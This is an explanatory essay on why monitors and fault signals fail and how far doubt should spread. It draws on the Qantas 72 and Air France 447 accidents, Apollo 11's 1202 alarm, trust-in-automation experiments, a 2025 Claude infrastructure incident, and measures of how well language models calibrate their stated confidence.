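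Aviation has some of the best-documented monitors, and two accidents with the Airbus A330 show how they can go wrong. Three identical units on the aircraft supply its other computers with *air data*, such as airspeed, and *inertial data*, such as pitch attitude (the angle of the nose above or below the horizon). The air data include the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls.

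A *self-test* sends a known input through part of a system and checks the result. According to ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), an investigation report from Australia's transport safety agency, the units regularly send a pattern of ones and zeros along their data lines, read it back and compare it with the original. This tests the transmitters and receivers, but not whether the processor put the right numbers on the lines.

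Another method is to *compare redundant channels*. The *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French accident investigation agency BEA, describes how the A330's flight control computers handle three measured airspeeds. They normally use the middle value. If one speed deviates too far from the others, they reject it and average the remaining two. If those two also disagree, the computers can't determine which is wrong, so they reject both and switch to a mode with fewer automatic protections. Comparison can detect a fault without a theory of how a channel might fail, as long as the channels don't all go wrong together.

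Each value that the A330's units send carries a *validity flag*, a status code that indicates, for example, normal operation, a failure warning or no computed data. The receiving computers can ignore values that the unit has marked as invalid, but the flag is only as reliable as the test that sets it.

Monitors can also *look for unfamiliar or implausible values*. The A330's computers react if the airspeed appears to fall by more than 30 knots in one second, since an airliner doesn't normally slow down that fast. The input check in the Annalise X-ray product is another example.

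All these methods can fail when the same fault affects both the output and the check on it. The A330 calculates several quantities from the pressure of the oncoming air, which it measures with small tubes called pitot probes. In an example from BEA, ice blocks a probe at 35,000 feet. The indicated airspeed falls from 272 knots to 97, the altitude reads about 300 feet too low, and the calculated wind changes from a 30-knot headwind to a 249-knot tailwind. A monitor that checked the airspeed against that wind would find no problem, because both were calculated from the same bad pressure.

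For the chest scan, suppose that half of all faults also stop the monitor from signaling, perhaps because both programs use the same corrupted copy of the image. The monitor then detects 45% of faults instead of 90%. The chance of a fault is 16% after a signal and 1.2% after silence, and the latter is more than five times the chance at 90% detection. The operator would see no difference on the screen. A hospital that had tested the monitor only on faults planted in the tool, with the monitor's own input left clean, would still report a 90% detection rate.

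Bloomfield and Rushby want designers to place as little trust as possible in AI components and to surround them with simpler "guards" that check their behaviour while they run. But a guard for a self-driving car, for example, must also perceive other vehicles, and it may need AI to do so. They propose using diverse systems and several layers of guards, ending in conventional software that engineers can verify thoroughly. A scan monitor has the same problem. If its developers trained it on the same images as the nodule detector, both may treat an unfamiliar image as normal. Different code and training data would make shared errors less likely, though some images are hard for any system.

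### Wrong values marked as valid: Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas A330 was cruising from Singapore towards Perth when one of its three data units began sending brief, wildly wrong values. Two minutes later the flight control computers pushed the nose down, and most people not wearing a seat belt hit the ceiling. A second, weaker dive followed. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured.

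The faulty unit reported a fault, but only for part of its data. The ATSB found that it marked its inertial data, such as pitch attitude, as invalid, and the crew received a message about the inertial part. Its air data, including airspeed and angle of attack, were also wrong, but the unit sent them as valid except for a few moments. Another unit detected the air-data problem, but the crew got no message about the air-data part until 33 minutes after the trouble began, when both dives were over.

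The dangerous values were for angle of attack. One spike gave 50.6 degrees, when the readings before and after it were 2.1. The flight control computers compared all three units and normally used the average of units 1 and 2. If one of these two deviated, the computers used an earlier value for 1.2 seconds. This worked well against single spikes, but not against two spikes 1.2 seconds apart. The computers then responded as though the aircraft were close to a stall.

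The manufacturer had estimated that the unit's self-tests would detect 93.5% of all failures, and 98.5% of those in the processor module, where this problem probably arose. The processor seems to have attached the value of one quantity to the label of another. None of the self-tests checked for that, because the manufacturer hadn't thought of it when listing the ways the unit could fail. A detection rate is an average over the faults used to calculate it, and the monitor may catch almost none of some other kind. The 90% in the chest-scan example has the same weakness. The manufacturer's estimate may still have been roughly right as an average, since investigators know of only three occurrences of this failure in more than 128 million hours of operation.

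Two checks might have exposed the bad angle of attack, but neither was running at the time. One compared a unit's value with those from the other two units, but only during take-off. The other compared the angle of attack with the pitch attitude in level flight, using inertial data. This check would have stopped once the unit correctly marked its inertial data as invalid, so a correct fault signal about one set of data switched off a test of another. Even if the check had kept running, it would not have prevented the accident, because a failed test would only have produced a note for maintenance staff.

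The faulty unit also sent false fault messages. The flight record lists 22 different messages to the crew, and the ATSB attributes eight of them to false fault reports from the unit, including reports that both GPS receivers had failed. These false reports probably came from the same confusion of values and labels, since the unit sent its fault reports over the same data lines as its air data. Many brief stall and overspeed alarms also sounded.

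Someone who applied the argument at the start of this section would have dismissed all of this as noise from a broken machine, but the inertial-fault message was correct. Even the false GPS messages were good evidence that something was wrong with the unit, because a healthy unit was unlikely to produce them. The crew would have been wrong to believe that the GPS had failed, but also wrong to conclude that all was well, since the appearance of a false message can still indicate a fault.

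The captain dealt with this by using sources that the fault had not affected. The speed and altitude on his own display were fluctuating, while those on the first officer's display and the standby instruments were steady. Nothing else suggested that the aircraft was near a stall or flying too fast. He flew by the other instruments for the rest of the flight. An operator with only one display could not have done so.

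### A warning that stopped during the stall: Air France flight 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris lost its autopilot over the Atlantic after ice crystals probably blocked its pitot probes. The airspeed readings became inconsistent, and the flight controls dropped to a mode without automatic protection against stalling. The pilots' inputs then led the aircraft into a stall that lasted until it hit the sea, killing all 228 people on board.

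In that mode the pilots depended on a stall warning, a voice calling "stall" followed by a cricket-like sound. The warning sounds when the highest valid angle of attack passes a threshold. But the sensors need enough airflow to measure the angle properly, so if all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, the system treats every angle of attack as invalid and the warning cannot sound. BEA explains that this rule is meant especially to prevent spurious warnings.

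According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, the stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and the pilots did not mention it. It stopped shortly after the captain returned to the cockpit, although the aircraft was still stalled. The ice had cleared by then, but the stall was so deep that the measured speeds had become too low to count as valid. When the pilot at the controls later lowered the nose, which is how a pilot gets out of a stall, the speeds became valid again and the warning returned.

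For part of the stall, the warning sounded when the nose was lowered and stopped when it was raised, the opposite of what a pilot would expect. Anyone who used the alarm to judge the control inputs would have concluded that lowering the nose was the mistake. It is uncertain whether the crew reasoned this way. The Flight Safety Foundation says they either took the stall warnings for false alarms or mistook the shaking of the aircraft for a sign of excessive speed.

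BEA found that the warning system had worked as designed. Bloomfield and Rushby list this crash among *system failures*, in which components that each meet their requirements interact in ways nobody anticipated. The warning could be silent either because the angle of attack was safe or because the system had no angle-of-attack reading that it treated as valid. The first explanation is nearly always right in ordinary flight, but nearly always wrong when the measured speed is below 60 knots in mid-air, because then either the aircraft has stalled or the speed measurements are faulty.

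A separate "stall warning unavailable" signal would have distinguished the two, but it would have given an overloaded crew one more message to deal with. According to the magazine Flying, BEA recommended a review of how the warning works at very low speeds. The designers of a scan monitor face the same choice. If the monitor can't process an image and stays silent, the operator will assume the scan passed. The 0.2% chance of a fault after silence applies only if the monitor ran.

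### What high stated confidence is worth

Petrov faced the opposite problem in 1983, when the system reported five missiles and gave the alert its highest certainty rating, with no fault signal. He was right to dismiss the alert, but that may have been luck.

A high confidence rating is evidence only to the extent that the system gives it less often when its answer is wrong than when it is right. The system based its rating on satellite data, in which sunlight reflected from clouds could look like a launch. On a night with such reflections, it might have given the highest rating whether or not there were any missiles. If the same patch of light produced all five detections, together they were no stronger evidence than one.

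As a hypothetical example, suppose the chance of an American attack on a given night was 1 in 100,000. Suppose also that the system would give its highest rating on 99% of nights with an attack and, because of reflections or other errors, on one night in 1,000 without one. After such an alert, the chance of a real attack would be about 1%, roughly a thousand times higher than before, but the alert would still almost certainly be false.

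The calculation can also include Petrov's point about the small number of missiles. If only 1 in 100 real attacks would begin with just five missiles, but half of all false alerts would show that number, the chance of a real attack falls further, to about 1 in 5,000. The result depends heavily on the prior. If the prior chance of an attack were 1 in 100, as in an acute crisis, the same alert would make a real attack about ten times as likely as a false alarm, before taking the number of missiles into account. Petrov could not have known any of these figures precisely, but he knew that attacks were rare and that this one looked odd, which was enough to make the system's certainty rating a poor guide.

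It was too early for ground radar to detect any missiles, so the lack of a radar detection had a likelihood ratio of 1. A few minutes later, it would have been strong evidence against an attack. The lack of an alert from a monitor that had not finished checking a scan would also have a likelihood ratio of 1.

People's certainty needs the same scrutiny. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a witness who saw a murder at close range and is confident of having picked out the right man. The witness then learns that eyewitnesses are generally overconfident, especially if they were under stress. Feeling sure does little to answer this concern, since mistaken witnesses often feel sure too.

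Suppose the chest scan tool, when working properly, labels 80% of its correct readings and 40% of its wrong ones "high confidence". If it reads a sound scan as "nodule present", the label raises the chance of a nodule from 89% to 94%. But a fault may corrupt the confidence score along with the reading. If faulty scans get the label 80% of the time whether the reading is right or wrong, the label raises the chance of a nodule on a flagged scan only from 68% to 70%. High confidence should not override the fault signal unless the operator has reason to think the confidence score would have dropped if the fault were real.

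## How far should doubt spread beyond the flagged output?

The 68% estimate applies to one patient, but the operator has a whole day's scans to deal with. The same tool analyzed the previous patient's scan and will analyze the next one, and it may have reported other findings on the flagged image. The problem may affect many of these outputs or only one.

If a reported fault is real, another output deserves doubt only to the extent that it probably shares the fault's cause. An output that looks unrelated may depend on the same corrupted file as the flagged one, while another on the same screen may not.

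| Cause of the fault | Outputs that share the cause | Outputs that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Input: the patient moved during the X-ray | Every finding on that image, including the radiologist's own and any other tool's | Findings on other patients |
| Component: the nodule detector mishandles one image format | Nodule readings on all images in that format | Readings of the same images by a separate fracture detector |
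| Software version: an update introduced a bug | Everything the changed code has produced since the update | Readings from before the update |
| Time period: a server cut off the edges of images for one afternoon | All readings of images that passed through the server that afternoon | That morning's readings |

On Qantas flight 72, one of the three data units was faulty but marked only its inertial data as invalid. Its air data came from the same faulty unit, so it deserved doubt too, unlike the data from the other two units.

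### When all of a source's reports stand or fall together

The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann give a simple model of shared reliability in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). A single hidden variable determines whether a source is reliable, and it governs all of the source's reports. A reliable source always reports the truth. An unreliable source gives a positive report with a fixed probability, a, whatever the truth is. If ρ is the probability that the source is reliable, then:

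p(positive report | claim true) = ρ + (1 − ρ)a

p(positive report | claim false) = (1 − ρ)a

Suppose the operator is 80% sure that the scan tool is reliable in this sense, and an unreliable tool would return "nodule present" half the time. The reading then raises the chance of a nodule from 30% to 79%. A CT scan then shows whether a different patient has a nodule. If it confirms the tool's reading for that patient, the tool is more likely to be reliable, and the original patient's chance of a nodule rises to 88%. If it contradicts the tool, the original patient's chance drops back to 30%, because in this model a reliable source never makes a mistake, so a single error means that none of the source's other reports provide any evidence.

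In this model, trust spreads as well as doubt. Two positive reports from one source can support a claim more than one report from each of two sources, because each report from the single source makes the other more credible. For instance, if ρ is 0.3 and a is 0.1, two "nodule present" readings of a patient raise the chance of a nodule to 95% when they come from one tool and to 92% when they come from two. But this assumes that an unreliable tool gives a fresh random answer each time. Most scan tools would presumably give the same answer if they read the same image twice, so the second reading would add nothing.

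The model fits a witness who lies throughout, and faults that affect everything a source produces, such as a corrupted model file or a display that swaps its labels. It is too harsh on a tool that makes occasional mistakes even when sound. If a sound tool is right 95% of the time, a faulty one is right 50% of the time, and the chance that the tool is sound starts at 80%, a proven error lowers that chance to 29%, not to zero.

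A single reliability variable shared by all scans doesn't fit a local fault. If a patient moved during the X-ray, the reading of that image may be worthless, but the tool is as reliable as before on everyone else's. Each scan then needs its own reliability variable, and the operator can't learn about the others from any one of them. The operator often doesn't know whether a fault is shared or local, so the right amount of doubt about the other scans lies between none and what a shared fault would justify.

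### What the next scan reveals

Suppose that an engineer confirms the fault on the flagged scan, and that past records give a 20% chance that such a fault affects every scan that day. If it does, the monitor will flag each later scan with probability 0.9. If the fault was local, the monitor will flag later scans at its usual rate of 6.7%, the 670 in 10,000 from the earlier example. The next scan also gets a flag. The chance that the fault is shared is now:

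(0.2 × 0.9) / [(0.2 × 0.9) + (0.8 × 0.067)] = 0.180 / 0.234 = 0.77

One further flag has raised the chance of a shared fault from 20% to about 77%, and another on the following scan would raise it to 98%. If the first of these two scans had passed without a flag, the chance would have fallen from 20% to under 3%.

On an ordinary day, a flagged "nodule present" means a 68% probability of a nodule. If the next patient after a confirmed fault gets the same flagged reading, the probability is only 37%, because the tool is then probably no better than chance on every scan. An unflagged "nodule present" for that patient still means about 87%, compared with 89% on an ordinary day. An operator who stopped trusting the tool for the whole day after one confirmed fault would discard many readings that are almost as reliable as usual.

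Without the engineer's confirmation, two flags in a row are much weaker evidence of a shared fault. After the first flag, the chance of any fault is only 27%, and the chance of a shared fault is about 5%. The second flag raises the chance of a shared fault to 43%.

A run of flags can also come from a broken monitor. If there were a 5% chance that the monitor had started flagging nearly everything, the second flag after a confirmed fault would make a shared fault in the tool 65% likely and a broken monitor 16% likely. Either problem would produce more flags, so more flags can't show which one is present. The tool can instead be run on a few scans with known answers, since only a faulty tool would get many of them wrong.

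### Outputs from before the fault came to light

Earlier outputs are harder to deal with because people have already acted on them. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, addresses the same problem with instruments. A laboratory that finds an instrument defective must take it out of service, examine the effect of the defect, and analyse the impact on previous results. Where necessary, it must also notify customers and recall the work. The laboratory must find out which earlier results the defect could have affected, but it doesn't have to presume that they are wrong.

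The last check that the instrument passed usually limits how far back the review has to go. Suppose the hospital tests the scan tool on known cases early every Monday, and on Friday an engineer finds a fault that has reduced it to chance. The fault could have begun at the start of any of the five days, with equal probability. Leaving aside the ordinary local faults, the week's readings are worth the following:

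| Day of the reading | Chance that the fault had begun | Chance of a nodule after "nodule present" | Chance of a nodule after "no nodule" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 20% | 72% | 7% |
| Wednesday | 60% | 48% | 17% |
| Friday | 100% | 30% | 30% |

When the tool is working, a "no nodule" reading leaves about a 2% chance of a nodule, so even Monday's negative readings now carry three times the usual risk. Nobody is likely to check these readings, because the patients may have gone home. Patients with a "nodule present" reading may already have had a follow-up scan, which would expose a mistake. The reviewer should probably start with Friday's negative readings and work backwards.

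Such a review depends on a record of the software version and time of each reading. Without that record, the hospital can't tell which readings a faulty update could have affected, so it has to treat every reading from the period as suspect.

Users of AI services often lack these records. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that three infrastructure bugs intermittently degraded its Claude models' responses between August and early September 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* describes how some requests went to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses too often. Users can spot odd characters, but a response that is merely worse than it should have been is a silent failure. Anthropic admitted that it took too long to notice the problems internally.

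Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues*, an extract from a trade-press story, reports that the routing error affected 16% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model in its worst hour, on 31 August. Even then, the error did not affect the other 84%. A user who later discarded every answer from those weeks may have thrown away mostly sound ones, though some did deserve checking.

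How much a user should have doubted other answers after finding a bad one depended on how the service assigned requests to servers. Suppose a user sent ten requests during the worst hour. If the service assigned each one independently, there was an 83% chance that at least one was misrouted, but finding one would have been no evidence about the other nine. If the service instead sent all of a user's requests to the same server, there was only a 16% chance that any were misrouted, but one misrouted request would have meant that all ten were. The average number of misrouted requests is the same in both cases. A user who sees only the answers can't easily tell which case applies.

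Anthropic's notices helped users only after the fact. On 12 September, *Model output quality* (2025), the incident log on Anthropic's status page, added an older model, Opus 3, to those affected by one of the problems. Opus 3 users then had reason to doubt answers they might already have used. By then Anthropic had deployed fixes for all the causes it had identified, so the notice was a better reason to review old answers than to distrust new ones.

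### Apollo 11: doubt confined to the right part

On 20 July 1969, Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin were descending towards the Moon when their guidance computer displayed the alarm code 1202. Neither of them knew what it meant. If it had meant the computer was miscalculating their position or speed, they might have had to abandon the landing.

The code indicated an *executive overflow*. The program that scheduled the computer's jobs had run out of the small areas of memory it needed to hold them, because the computer had more work than it could finish in time. The extra load came from the rendezvous radar, which the astronauts didn't need for landing. A switch setting and an electrical mismatch caused the radar's circuits to send the computer a stream of meaningless signals, and counting them took up more than a tenth of its time.

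The software was designed to restart when this happened. It cleared the waiting jobs and resumed the essential ones, which steered the lander, controlled its engine and tracked its position and speed. It dropped less important work, including a display of altitude data that Aldrin had requested. The alarm was therefore a reason to doubt that the computer would complete every task, but not to doubt the guidance calculations it kept running.

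The controllers in Houston knew this because they had made the opposite decision in a simulation a few weeks earlier. Steve Bales, the guidance officer, had called an abort after a similar alarm, and the instructors told him afterwards that the abort was unnecessary. Jack Garman, an engineer who supported Bales, then listed the program alarms and the right response to each. On the day of the landing, they took less than half a minute to decide that the descent could continue, as long as the alarm did not keep recurring and nothing else was wrong.

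That condition mattered because constant restarts could eventually have taken time from the guidance calculations. Four more alarms followed before touchdown, but they were brief, and the lander kept flying normally. Controllers could also compare the computer's altitude with the landing radar's measurements, which gave them evidence independent of the list. If the two altitudes had drifted apart, the same alarm would have justified much wider doubt.

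### Experiments in which people confined their doubt

Controllers with a list of alarm codes are unusually well prepared. Psychologists have studied how widely people with less expertise extend their doubt when one part of a system fails. *Component-specific trust* means judging each part on its own record, and *system-wide trust* means treating all the parts as one unit.

Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, had participants run a simulated milk pasteurisation plant. Lee (2020) later rebuilt the simulation and describes it in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*. A pump sent raw milk from a vat to a heater. A three-way valve then sent properly heated milk to the output, milk that was too cool back to the vat, and burned milk to waste. The pump could respond exactly as requested, with a constant error, or with a variable error, and its display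 could be accurate or wrong in the same two ways, which made nine versions of the plant.

Muir and Moray found that distrust in one function of a component reduced trust in another function of the same component, but didn't spread to an independent component in the plant or to other systems. Lee notes that there was no significant effect for the three-way valve in the experiment. The participants were six male engineering students who trained for seven sessions.

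It may have been reasonable for doubt to spread within a component. Operators see what a pump is doing largely through its display, so if they can't trust the display, they have weaker evidence that the pump is responding correctly. The finding that doubt didn't spread to other components is less secure, because with six participants a moderate loss of trust in the valve could easily fail to reach statistical significance.

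Lee's replications don't settle the matter. Lee asked participants only about the pump because the original study had found no effect for the valve. The earlier experiment, with 12 male students, not all of them engineers, found no effect of variable display errors on trust in the pump's control or its display. The later one, with 12 engineering students, found that such errors lowered trust in both, much as Muir and Moray would predict.

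### Experiments in which doubt spread

Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, reached a very different result. Their 36 participants each monitored two gauges during a simulated drone flight while keeping a cursor on a moving target. Each gauge had its own automated aid, and the aids differed in reliability. Participants seemed to combine their experience of both aids into a single estimate for the whole system rather than evaluate each aid separately.

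Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016), in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*, describe the journal version of the experiment, in which the aids were 100%, 85% or 75% reliable. They point out that with only two gauges, one bad aid made up half the system. Rice and Geels (2010), in *Using system-wide trust theory to make predictions about dependence*, therefore used four gauges, three of them with perfect aids, and removed the tracking task. The unreliable aid missed failures instead of giving false alarms, and doubt still spread to the good aids.

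Telling people about the aids did not solve the problem either. In *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, Geels, Rice and colleagues (2011) used four gauges with aids that were either 70% or 100% reliable. Information and feedback about the aids improved participants' overall performance, but how often they agreed with each aid showed that they still largely trusted the aids as a single system. Rice and colleagues describe a later experiment in which doubt spread even though only one of eight aids was unreliable, and it spread more strongly after false alarms than after misses.

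If participants had averaged the aids' reliability, adding gauges should have almost removed the effect. One aid at 70% and another at 100% average 85%, but one at 70% and seven at 100% average about 96%, which would have given participants little reason to treat the good aids differently. Perhaps people remember failures better than correct results.

Some initial suspicion of the other aids is reasonable, since similar aids may share a design flaw, but correct results should quickly remove it. Suppose a participant thinks there is a 20% chance that a second aid is also only 70% reliable. After ten correct results in a row, that chance should be below 1%. If the participant gets clear feedback, suspicion that lasts well beyond this point is hard to justify.

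### Oxygen masks and fuel lights

Doubt has spread even further in surveys about imaginary failures. In *System Wide Trust*, Mehta and Rice recruited 392 people online, half from the United States and half from India, and asked them to imagine a commercial flight. In some participants' scenarios, the automation that operated the oxygen masks failed. Everyone rated their trust in the masks, autopilot, wing flaps, landing gear and seat-back video screens on a scale from −3 to +3. They also rated their trust in the pilot, co-pilot, flight attendants, maintenance manager and the airline's chief executive.

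Trust fell in both the devices and the people. The failure still had a substantial effect when Mehta and Rice left out the ratings of the masks (a partial eta squared of 0.179, or about 18% of the variation left after the other factors). Americans reacted more strongly than Indians. The Americans' average rating of how they felt was 1.16 without the failure and −1.30 with it, compared with 1.03 and −0.51 for the Indians.

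These feelings seem to explain part of the loss of trust. Among the Indian participants, the total effect of the failure on trust in the other devices was −0.35 in standardised units, and about half of it remained after Mehta and Rice controlled for feelings. An emotional reaction may have spread the distrust. But the survey measured feelings and trust at about the same time, so people may instead have felt worse because they had judged the aircraft to be less safe.

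Rice and colleagues ran two similar surveys. In one, 94 Americans imagined a flight on which the oxygen masks dropped by mistake. In the other, 120 Americans imagined a rental car whose low-fuel light came on with the tank almost full. The fuel light's false alarm reduced trust in the car's other equipment, including the cruise control, power steering and antilock brakes.

People who said they felt negatively about automation failures lost more trust in the devices that had not failed. These negative feelings explained 21% of the variation in the flight survey and 18% in the car survey. Age, income and experience with automated devices did not predict the loss of trust. However, the failure group in the flight survey had only about 50 people, which could have been too few to detect a weaker influence.

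The respondents in these surveys may have been reasoning sensibly, though their answers are often read as evidence of an error. They had no record of the other devices' performance, and the same airline maintains all of them. A failure of the oxygen masks is some evidence of poor maintenance, which could also affect the other devices. It therefore makes sense to trust the maintenance manager less, and perhaps the landing gear too. It's harder to see why the failure should lower trust in the flight attendants. In the gauge experiments, by contrast, participants could learn that the other aids were reliable, so their continued doubt was more clearly a mistake.

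### Why the results differ

The pasteurisation and gauge experiments differ in too many ways for any one explanation to be certain, but practice is a likely factor. Muir and Moray's participants had seven training sessions, whereas Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022), in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, note that most later studies gave people about an hour or less with the system. They list three studies that ran over several days, and all three are among the few that found component-specific trust. Someone who has watched a valve work properly for hours has reason to keep trusting it when the pump fails.

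Workload may matter too. Lopez and colleagues suggest that people under time pressure or with a second task lack the time or attention to judge each aid separately, so they rely on all of them or none. This would fit Keller and Rice's study, which included a tracking task. But doubt still spread when Rice and Geels removed that task, so workload can't be the whole explanation.

The parts of the plant were also easier to tell apart, because a pump and a valve do different jobs, while the gauge aids all did the same one. Lopez and colleagues describe an experiment in which four simulated drones had different colours, sizes and wing shapes to make them more distinct. Participants still lost trust in all of them, perhaps because they kept thinking of each as just another drone.

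The apparent contrast could also come partly from how the researchers measured trust and how many people they tested. Muir and Moray asked six students to rate their trust, whereas some of the gauge experiments recorded how often participants went along with each aid. According to Lopez and colleagues, nobody had yet tested whether longer experience changes how people distribute their trust. Giving participants several days of practice at the gauge task would be one way to test this.

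### One voice or four

Lopez and colleagues tried to separate the parts of a system by giving each its own voice. In their study, 82 students adjusted the lights in four rooms of a simulated smart home, either by hand or through voice assistants. Half had one assistant for all the rooms, while the other half had a different assistant for each room, with its own name and voice.

The automation in every room worked perfectly for the first 12 trials. For the next 48, the living room automation was 60% reliable. When it failed, the assistant announced that it had been unable to adjust the living room lights correctly, so the fault signal named the affected room. Participants rated their trust in each room's automation from 0 to 100 after each stage.

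| Room | One voice, before and after | Four voices, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Living room (became unreliable) | 47, then 21 | 45, then 24 |
| Bedroom | 45, then 68 | 46, then 42 |
| Kitchen | 46, then 65 | 45, then 43 |
| Dining room | 46, then 63 | 44, then 41 |

With four voices, trust fell significantly only for the living room. With one voice, trust in the other rooms changed too, but it rose. Lopez and colleagues count this as system-wide trust because the failure of one part coincided with a change in trust in the others. But it is the opposite of what happened in the gauge experiments, where doubt spread. Participants may have thought better of the working rooms by comparison with the living room.

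Lopez and colleagues also consider whether people with one voice were simply learning how reliable the good rooms were. A trust rating of about 45 was very low for automation that had made no mistakes, so a higher rating would be more accurate. They doubt this explanation because only the reliability of a different room changed between the two stages. More practice alone wouldn't explain why only people with one voice raised their ratings.

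The voices had no statistically significant effect on what people did. Across both groups, participants automated the living room less after it became unreliable and the other rooms more. The averages differed in the same direction as the trust ratings, but this could have been chance. Participants who heard one voice automated the bedroom on 35% of trials before the change and 51% after it, compared with 38% and 35% for those who heard four voices. The task was also easy and had no time limit, so people could set the lights by hand whenever they liked.

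None of these experiments used a language model. The smart-home study comes closest to a current AI assistant, but it used recorded-sounding computer voices in a simple simulation. A modern assistant resembles the one-voice condition because a single speaker presents the results of several components. It may answer one question from a web search, another by running code and a third from the language model alone. If the search fails, the user has reason to doubt the answers that relied on it, but not a sum that the code calculated from the user's own figures. The user can make that distinction only if the assistant shows which component produced each answer. A fault in the language model itself would cast doubt on every answer, because the model writes them all and could misreport even a correct sum.

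## How much do a language model's own statements of doubt or error reveal?

The same language model produces both an answer and any warning attached to it, such as "I'm not certain about this," so whatever made the answer wrong may also have made the warning unreliable. Researchers can still measure how well such statements track mistakes, and they have studied both doubts that come with an answer and admissions of error that come after a user objects.

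### Calibration and discrimination

*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and how often the answers given at that confidence are right. The usual measure is *expected calibration error* (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, find the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers. If bin b holds n_b of the n answers:

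ECE = sum over bins of (n_b / n) × |average confidence in b − share right in b|

The *Brier score* is calculated answer by answer. Let c be the stated confidence, and let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then:

Brier score = average of (c − y)²

Lower is better for both measures. *Discrimination* is how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Its usual measure is the *area under the ROC curve* (AUROC). The curve shows, for every possible confidence threshold, what share of right answers and what share of wrong answers lie above it. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half:

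AUROC = p(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ p(c_right = c_wrong)

A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. An example with three hypothetical tools shows how the measures differ. Each tool answers the same 100 questions and gets the same 80 right.

| Tool | Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% on every answer | 0 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| B | 95% on 80 answers (76 right), 20% on the other 20 (4 right) | 0 | 0.07 | 0.88 |
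| C | 99% on the same 80 answers, 90% on the same 20 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.88 |

Tool A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores can't identify any of its errors, because its 20 wrong answers have the same 80% confidence as its right ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also warns about this problem with constant confidence, and *CALIBER* (2026) reports AUROC alongside the other two measures for this reason.

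Tool C is badly calibrated but much more useful than Tool A to an operator who knows its record. When it reports 90% confidence, it is right only one time in five, so that report is a strong sign that the answer is wrong. An operator who trusted the number would accept 16 wrong answers.

### Three ways to obtain a confidence estimate

One method uses *token probabilities*, which a language model computes for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) as it writes. For a multiple-choice question, a researcher can stop the model just before the letter of its answer and read the probabilities it gives to A, B, C and D. The method is less direct in free text because each probability applies to a particular wording. A model that writes "Canberra" half the time and "It's Canberra" the other half gives each wording only 50%, even though it always names the same city.

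ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConfidenceBench* that companies often don't release these probabilities for their commercial models, and cite evidence that training on human feedback distorts them. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found the same pattern as in tool C among several open models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and GLM-4 families. Their confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones well but had a high ECE.

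The simplest way to gauge a model's confidence is to ask for it, either as a number from 0 to 100 or as a verbal hedge such as "probably". The model generates the number the same way it generates the rest of its text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model learns how people express confidence rather than how often they are right when they express it. This is a reason to expect the numbers to be inaccurate, but the only way to find out is to compare them with how often the model is right. A hedge is harder to check because the user must first guess what percentage it stands for.

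The third method is *agreement among repeated samples*. A researcher asks the same question many times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and takes the share of the most common answer as the confidence. This measures how stable the answer is. It takes many times as much computation as a single answer. Even many samples leave some doubt. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) drew 21 answers to each question in a set and calculated that 21 identical answers are still compatible with a 13% chance of a different one.

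Token probabilities and agreement often give similar results. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) found that when the two leading options had similar probabilities, the model was more likely to change its answer after the options were reordered. The gap between the two probabilities distinguished answers that changed from those that didn't with a median AUC of 0.85. But all three methods can miss the same mistake. A model that has learned a common misconception may give the wrong answer a high probability, repeat it in every sample and state its confidence as 95%.

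Repeated sampling and stated confidence give different results when a model makes something up. If asked several times for the fifth word of a book's seventh chapter, the model might give a different word each time but always state 90% confidence. The changing answers show that it is guessing, despite the high stated confidence. Users of chat assistants mostly see stated confidence, and most of the evidence below concerns that.

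### How well current models state their confidence

Kadavath and colleagues reported in 2022 that language models could express calibrated confidence with suitable prompting. To test 15 newer models, ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private so that no model could have seen them in training. A quarter needed precise arithmetic, a quarter spatial reasoning and a quarter exact recall of words from well-known texts. The rest were about practically unknowable facts, such as the colour of a kiosk on a Madrid street corner on a given day. Each model answered every question three times and gave a probability that it was right.

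The last column below, calculated from the accuracy figures, gives the Brier score each model would have received if it had stated its own overall accuracy every time, as tool A does.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 0.07 | 0.103 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 83% | 0.09 | 0.103 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 77% | 0.07 | 0.117 | 0.18 |
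| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67% | 0.12 | 0.191 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 0.20 | 0.213 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55% | 0.34 | 0.367 | 0.25 |

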